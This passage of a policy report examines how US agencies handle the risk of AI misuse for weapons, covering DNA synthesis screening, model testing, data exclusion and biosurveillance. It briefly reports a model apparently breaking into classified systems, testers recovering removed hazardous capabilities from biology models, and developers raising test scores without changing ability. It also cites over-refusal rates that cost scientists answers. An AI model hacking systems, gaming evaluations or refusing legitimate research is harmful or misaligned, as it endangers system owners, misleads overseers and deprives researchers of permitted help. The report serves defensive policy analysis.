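Nobody at DHS is clearly responsible for reducing the risk that AI is misused to build weapons of mass destruction. The transfer table has no line for AI, and the order to appoint a coordinator does not mention it. The team that assesses CBRN risks is the natural choice for this work. It moved with its $33 million to the department's Office of Strategy, Policy, and Plans, where the new coordinator is supposed to oversee it, and it may well have kept some of the people who wrote the 2024 report. If Congress accepts the budget request for 2027, the team's work will move again, to CISA.

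Outside DHS, CAISI leads the evaluation of models, the NNSA handles nuclear questions, and the Super Intelligence Force is due to make recommendations on biosecurity, among many other subjects. CAISI can find that a model gives good advice on a biological problem, but it is not set up to judge whether that advice would help a known kind of attacker overcome a known obstacle. The CWMD Office was trying to make such judgments in 2024, and no successor has publicly taken on that work.

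### Secrecy, science and withdrawn access

Giving this work to security agencies has drawbacks even if they have the staff to do it. One is that secrecy can hide weak evidence. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, told a Senate hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". An official who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press gave a milder account, in which Mythos had found certain weaknesses within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them. The NSA declined to comment, so the public cannot tell which account is more accurate.

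A similar confusion about biology could lead officials to restrict a whole field of research because of a test that no outsider could examine. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes improvements to the June order, objects to accepting powerful AI on the basis of "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". A government that says a model is too dangerous should also have to provide verifiable evidence. The NNSA's list of warning signs is a useful precedent, because the agency gave the company what it needed without revealing the underlying secrets.

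Security agencies also tend to sort people by nationality, which suits nuclear weapons better than medicine. Ten days after the June order, the administration told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic disabled them for all its customers and said that the security concern did not justify such a step. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists asked the government to reverse the directive, arguing that it took a good defensive tool away from Americans while attackers could do much the same work with other models.

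That dispute was about computer security, but a similar directive about biology would affect nearly all large American laboratories, because so many of their scientists come from abroad. Restrictions by nationality might keep out some hostile researchers, but honest researchers are the most likely to obey a new rule, and the state-linked scientists whom Anthropic caught in 2026 had evaded its regional restrictions.

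The third drawback is that either side can end cooperation suddenly. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions, because it wanted assurances about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Trump then ordered federal agencies to "immediately cease" using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out. An NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's products (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The department does not appear to have announced the result.

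The quarrel put at risk the best example of a security agency and a developer working together, although it had nothing to do with the nuclear classifier. It did not stop all cooperation, since intelligence agencies were testing Mythos with Anthropic a few months later. But developers deciding whether to share their models with the government now have to consider that a disagreement over one contract could affect the rest of their work together, as do agencies deciding whether to spend a year training staff on one company's system.

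Laws that require testing would make access more dependable, and two of the bills before Congress would do this for the Department of Energy and the NSA. But how well a legal duty works depends on the organisation that has to carry it out. Coyle points out, for example, that the U.S. Code still provides for an assistant secretary to head the CWMD Office, months after Congress broke the office up.

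## What agencies can do to reduce the risk

The sixth premise in the argument for government action is that workable measures exist. The CWMD Office's 2024 report listed many, none binding. Callahan told GZERO Media that her office was not asking for new powers or regulations "in the first instance". It would rely on developers' voluntary commitments and existing laws, such as export controls.

The table groups the main recommendations, which FedScoop and Defense One described, by the point at which each would act.

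| Point of action | What the CWMD Office recommended in 2024 | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | Standard tests for dangerous answers, outside testing before release, reports of hazards afterwards | Voluntary in the United States; a duty on developers of the most capable models in the European Union |
| Scientific data | Keeping some sensitive data out of public databases that developers could use for training | Some developers leave data out; there appears to be no general rule |
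| Materials and services | Customer checks for high-risk tools, more oversight of remote-controlled laboratories | Mostly voluntary, apart from a new rule on synthetic DNA for federally funded research |
| Detection and response | AI for disease surveillance and diagnosis, legal protection for people who report dangers | DHS plans to expand biosurveillance; the legal protection does not appear to exist |

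In her summary of the report, *A/S Callahan Discusses the DHS CBRN AI Report*, Callahan also suggested that the government could set stricter standards for scientists through the terms of their grants. This needs no new law, and the White House used the same method for synthetic DNA in 2026.

### Testing models before release

Testing a model before release gives its developer time to strengthen the safeguards or delay the launch. The developer has to give testers access, and people who understand the weapons have to tell them what to look for. The CWMD Office wanted the government to write standard lines of questioning and define which answers were unacceptably dangerous. It also wanted to train testers on specific high-risk subjects if they passed background checks or held security clearances.

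The nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with the NNSA is good evidence that this kind of cooperation can produce a working safeguard. There is no comparable evidence that a release test has prevented an attack, and such evidence would be hard to get.

A standard set of questions would let officials compare developers, but it would soon go out of date. Chan and colleagues warn that a model may have been trained on similar questions, and that developers can improve a score without changing the underlying ability. Keeping the questions secret would make them useful for longer. Chan and colleagues also point out that connecting a model to other software can make it more capable, so evaluators should test the whole system. A refusal is not always a good sign of safety. In one benchmark they cite, a model's refusals were a poor guide to how hazardous its protein designs were.

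The larger weakness in the United States is that no agency has clear power to hold back a model if tests show that it has dangerous biological capabilities. The American AI Security Act would largely fill this gap if Congress passed it.

### Keeping hazardous data out of models

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. The developers of Evo 2, the DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect people. For this to work widely, the scientists who run public databases would have to cooperate too. Otherwise, another developer could train on the material the first one left out.

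Leaving hazardous data out of a model's training makes misuse harder but does not prevent it. Chan and colleagues report that other researchers later restored some of Evo 2's missing ability, though only to a modest level. Testers also got ESM3, a protein model, to reproduce known hazardous proteins in a large fraction of attempts, although its developers had removed sequences of concern. Leaving data out probably hinders beginners most, but design tools mainly help specialists, who are also best able to undo the restriction.

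Removing data also hinders scientific research. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein models to predict how the virus would change and to speed up work on vaccines, and a model trained on little data about human viruses is less useful for both. Chan and colleagues mention a proposal for tiered controls that would apply the strictest rules only to the data most useful for misuse. These controls make more sense for new data than for old, since nobody can withdraw sequences that thousands of laboratories have already copied.

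Two bills introduced in September 2026 would give DHS a role in protecting biological data. According to National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure*, one would have CISA oversee the security of systems that hold genetic data. That oversight could make theft harder, but it would not limit which data developers may use to train AI models.

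### Customer checks for high-risk tools

Banks have to find out who their customers are before they open an account. The CWMD Office suggested similar "Know Your Customer" rules for the most dangerous scientific tools and services. A developer could publish its harmless tools freely, give vetted scientists access to riskier ones, and keep the most dangerous on its own servers. Cloud computing companies and remote laboratories would have to check their customers too.

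These checks work best against outsiders with no plausible reason to use the tool, and are much weaker against insiders. Bruce Ivins, the government researcher whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, would have passed almost any check. The scientists whom Anthropic caught in 2026 had real scientific jobs but still evaded its location restrictions. Companies therefore need to look at how people use a tool as well as who they are.

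Many biological tools do not require an account. In the survey of 57 advanced tools that Chan and colleagues cite, 82.5% had at least one open-source component. The surveyors found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to get, so developers were not generally restricting the riskier ones. The number of tools is also growing fast, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

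Chan and colleagues find no binding system for verifying who gets access to models. Agencies could start with remote laboratories, because there are few of them and their staff already handle each customer's work. They could also require scientists who build a high-risk tool with federal money to check its users, as Callahan suggests.

### Protected reporting of dangerous findings

A scientist who accidentally makes something dangerous may keep quiet for fear of prosecution. Callahan wanted people in laboratories and at suppliers to speak up when something looked wrong, and to have a "safe harbor" from civil or criminal action if they did. She told GZERO Media that this protection might need regulation. DHS could not offer it alone, because prosecutors would have to honour it.

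The best evidence that early warnings help comes from a study published in *Science* in October 2025. Researchers found that some AI-redesigned protein sequences could evade the software that DNA suppliers use to check orders. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that they disclosed the weakness responsibly and that the companies had shipped fixes before the paper appeared. But these researchers had only run computer tests and had little reason to fear prosecution, so their example is weak evidence that someone who had broken a rule would come forward.

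Full immunity would also protect reckless people. A narrower promise, limited to honest mistakes that people report promptly, would avoid much of this problem.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

DNA synthesis turns a sequence on a computer into a physical molecule. A supplier compares each order with known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

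Many suppliers already screen orders voluntarily. Jason Gammack, whose company is one of them, describes this as largely an honour system. He argues in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a supplier that skips screening may win the business, because screening costs money and delays some orders.

#### The American policy of November 2026

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a national DNA screening policy, 15 months after the deadline Trump had set in an executive order. It replaces a 2024 framework. The terms below come from *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers.

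- Anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. The same applies to benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory.
- Suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of which DNA is made. They must use screening tools that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, has verified.
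- Suppliers must report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- A benchtop synthesizer must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The main improvement is that NIST will now test both suppliers and screening tools, whereas suppliers used to attest to their own compliance. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, says that Drew Endy, the Stanford biologist who doubts that chatbots have added much risk, calls this real progress. He also warns that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time and may not get the money. The policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding.

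The technical work recently fell behind in DNA screening. Suppliers were due to start checking on October 13, 2026, for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they do not resemble anything on a government list. Eleven days before that date, the guidance on how to do this had still not appeared, according to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026).

The policy also does not cover a large part of the market, namely private laboratories, companies and individuals who take no federal research money. Screening reaches these buyers, who would probably include any terrorist, only if suppliers choose to screen every customer, as many already do. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that the policy's rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones, so those already in use remain open to misuse. She added that scientists can alter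 DNA in many ways without ordering it from a supplier. Screening would also not stop an insider who takes a pathogen from a laboratory.

The penalties could also discourage the honest reporting Callahan wanted. One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution, which gives colleagues and administrators a reason to hide a mistake.

#### How much screening could achieve

Nobody can say how many attacks screening has prevented, but it is possible to work out what a better system might do. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

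If exactly 80% of suppliers screened, and nine out of ten of those caught a dangerous order, a customer who picked a supplier at random would have a 28% chance of getting the order through. Trying three suppliers independently would raise the chance of at least one success to 63%, but there would also be a 98% chance that at least one supplier flagged the customer. Reporting therefore matters as much as refusal, and it works only if the FBI or another agency follows up quickly. Joshua and colleagues also want to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers are lax, because an attacker who knew would not need to pick at random.

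#### Pending laws

Legislation could cover everyone who buys DNA in the United States. Senators Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, are backing the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741). The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, and set up a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI wants Congress to combine it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the next Congress. California's Assembly Bill 1864 would impose similar requirements in the state.

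Compulsory screening has unusually wide support. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the open letter of June 2026 that asked Congress to require it. Major DNA suppliers also want the law, and their support is more persuasive because they would bear most of the cost.

#### Screening abroad

Britain issued voluntary screening guidance in 2024, while the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a wider biotechnology law. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to follow them.

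That incentive does not work on suppliers that do not need American customers. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, and proposes adding screening to the American and Chinese governments' talks on AI. Screening is a promising subject for those talks because neither government would have to give up much and both would be safer.

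### Biosurveillance and border checks

Biosurveillance, which includes monitoring air and sewage for signs of disease, can give doctors and officials more time to respond, though it cannot stop an attacker from releasing a pathogen. If cases doubled every four days, authorities who acted 12 days sooner would start with an eighth as many cases.

DHS's Science and Technology Directorate has made biosurveillance one of its top three priorities. Wilkinson reports that at an event on September 22, 2026, its leaders described plans to hire staff, work more closely with industry and add testing sites, possibly in Austin, Miami and Seattle. The directorate already tests detection equipment in the New York subway. Julie Brewer, one of its leaders, said about 16 technologies were usually on trial there. She also wants to combine data that government bodies now hold separately.

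That month the directorate also launched its AI-Assisted Algorithmic Biodetection Prize Challenge, in which researchers compete to develop AI methods for identifying biological threats. A prize is a sensible way to find new ideas because the government does not have to choose a method in advance. But Chan and colleagues warn that gaps in reference databases and uneven monitoring can mislead AI systems, so laboratories and disease investigators must check the systems' alerts. David Alexander, the directorate's senior science adviser, also said that no single technology would solve the problem.

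Brewer promised "large investments", but Wilkinson reports no budget or timetable. Detection is worth paying for only if somebody can respond. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation.

American border officers can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*. Laboratory-made genetic material can look like a routine sample. The Department of Homeland Security could write a procedure and arrange laboratory support under its existing powers, but border checks cannot stop someone from sending a design as a computer file.

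### Open-weight models and where to spend the money

In 2024 Callahan told GZERO Media that open-source models were not the focus of her office's report. She was more concerned about what data a model contained than whether anyone could download it. Chan and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that controlling access is the most important safeguard because the developer's other safeguards depend on it. Evo 2 supports their view, since leaving out dangerous data did not stop people with the weights from restoring some of the ability. Developers can "lock" weights to make such changes harder, but informed testers have still recovered some capabilities.

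By contrast, a DNA supplier can refuse an order without knowing which model the customer used, and a hospital can treat patients without knowing whether the attackers used AI. The table uses invented figures to compare the two kinds of measure. It assumes that safeguards on company-run models stop 50% of the attempts that rely on those models, and that physical measures stop 30% of all attempts.

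| Share of AI-assisted attempts that use open-weight models | Attempts that model safeguards stop | Attempts that physical measures stop |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 30% |
| 50% | 25% | 30% |
| 80% | 10% | 30% |

The real figures for model safeguards would be lower if the people they blocked switched to open-weight models. Progress in AI can also weaken physical measures, because better design tools can produce harmful sequences that screening software does not recognise. But suppliers can update their software after a new model appears, as they did in 2025, whereas nobody can recall a model once its weights have been released.

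Public money should therefore go mainly to physical measures. Developers can pay for their own filters, but they have little reason to pay for NIST's tests of DNA suppliers, disease monitoring or hospital supplies. NIST's work looks like especially good value because the new screening policy depends on it. For chemical and radiological weapons, where DNA screening is irrelevant, the equivalent is to maintain the older controls on dangerous materials and restore the chemical security programme that lapsed in 2023.

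Testing models would still deserve some of the money. Many novices will use the best-known chatbots, whose safeguards can stop them. Testing matters most before an open-weight release, because the developer cannot reverse it.

### The cost to legitimate researchers

Filters on AI models can block people with good reasons to ask about pathogens or toxins. Reflection's Beam model, for example, failed to answer 2.8% of the harmless questions in its developer's test. At that rate, a biologist who asked 50 questions a week would miss one or two answers. The rate could be higher for people who study dangerous diseases, because their questions look more like an attacker's. These scientists may also be the ones most needed to respond to an attack.

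Vetted access would let approved scientists use a model with fewer restrictions, so fewer of their harmless requests would be refused. It would suit large universities better than small companies or independent researchers, who may find it harder to prove that their work is legitimate. A quick appeal to a human reviewer would help. Developers could also publish how often their models refuse harmless requests, so that officials could weigh those refusals against the harm the restrictions might prevent.

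DNA screening inconveniences scientists less often, because most orders match nothing dangerous. However, Esvelt expects the new policy to create a lot of work for the biosafety officers who oversee laboratories. Joshua and colleagues' targets for 2030 include both better screening and cheap, easy access for legitimate customers. Agencies should track both, because scientists who face long delays may turn to suppliers that do not screen.
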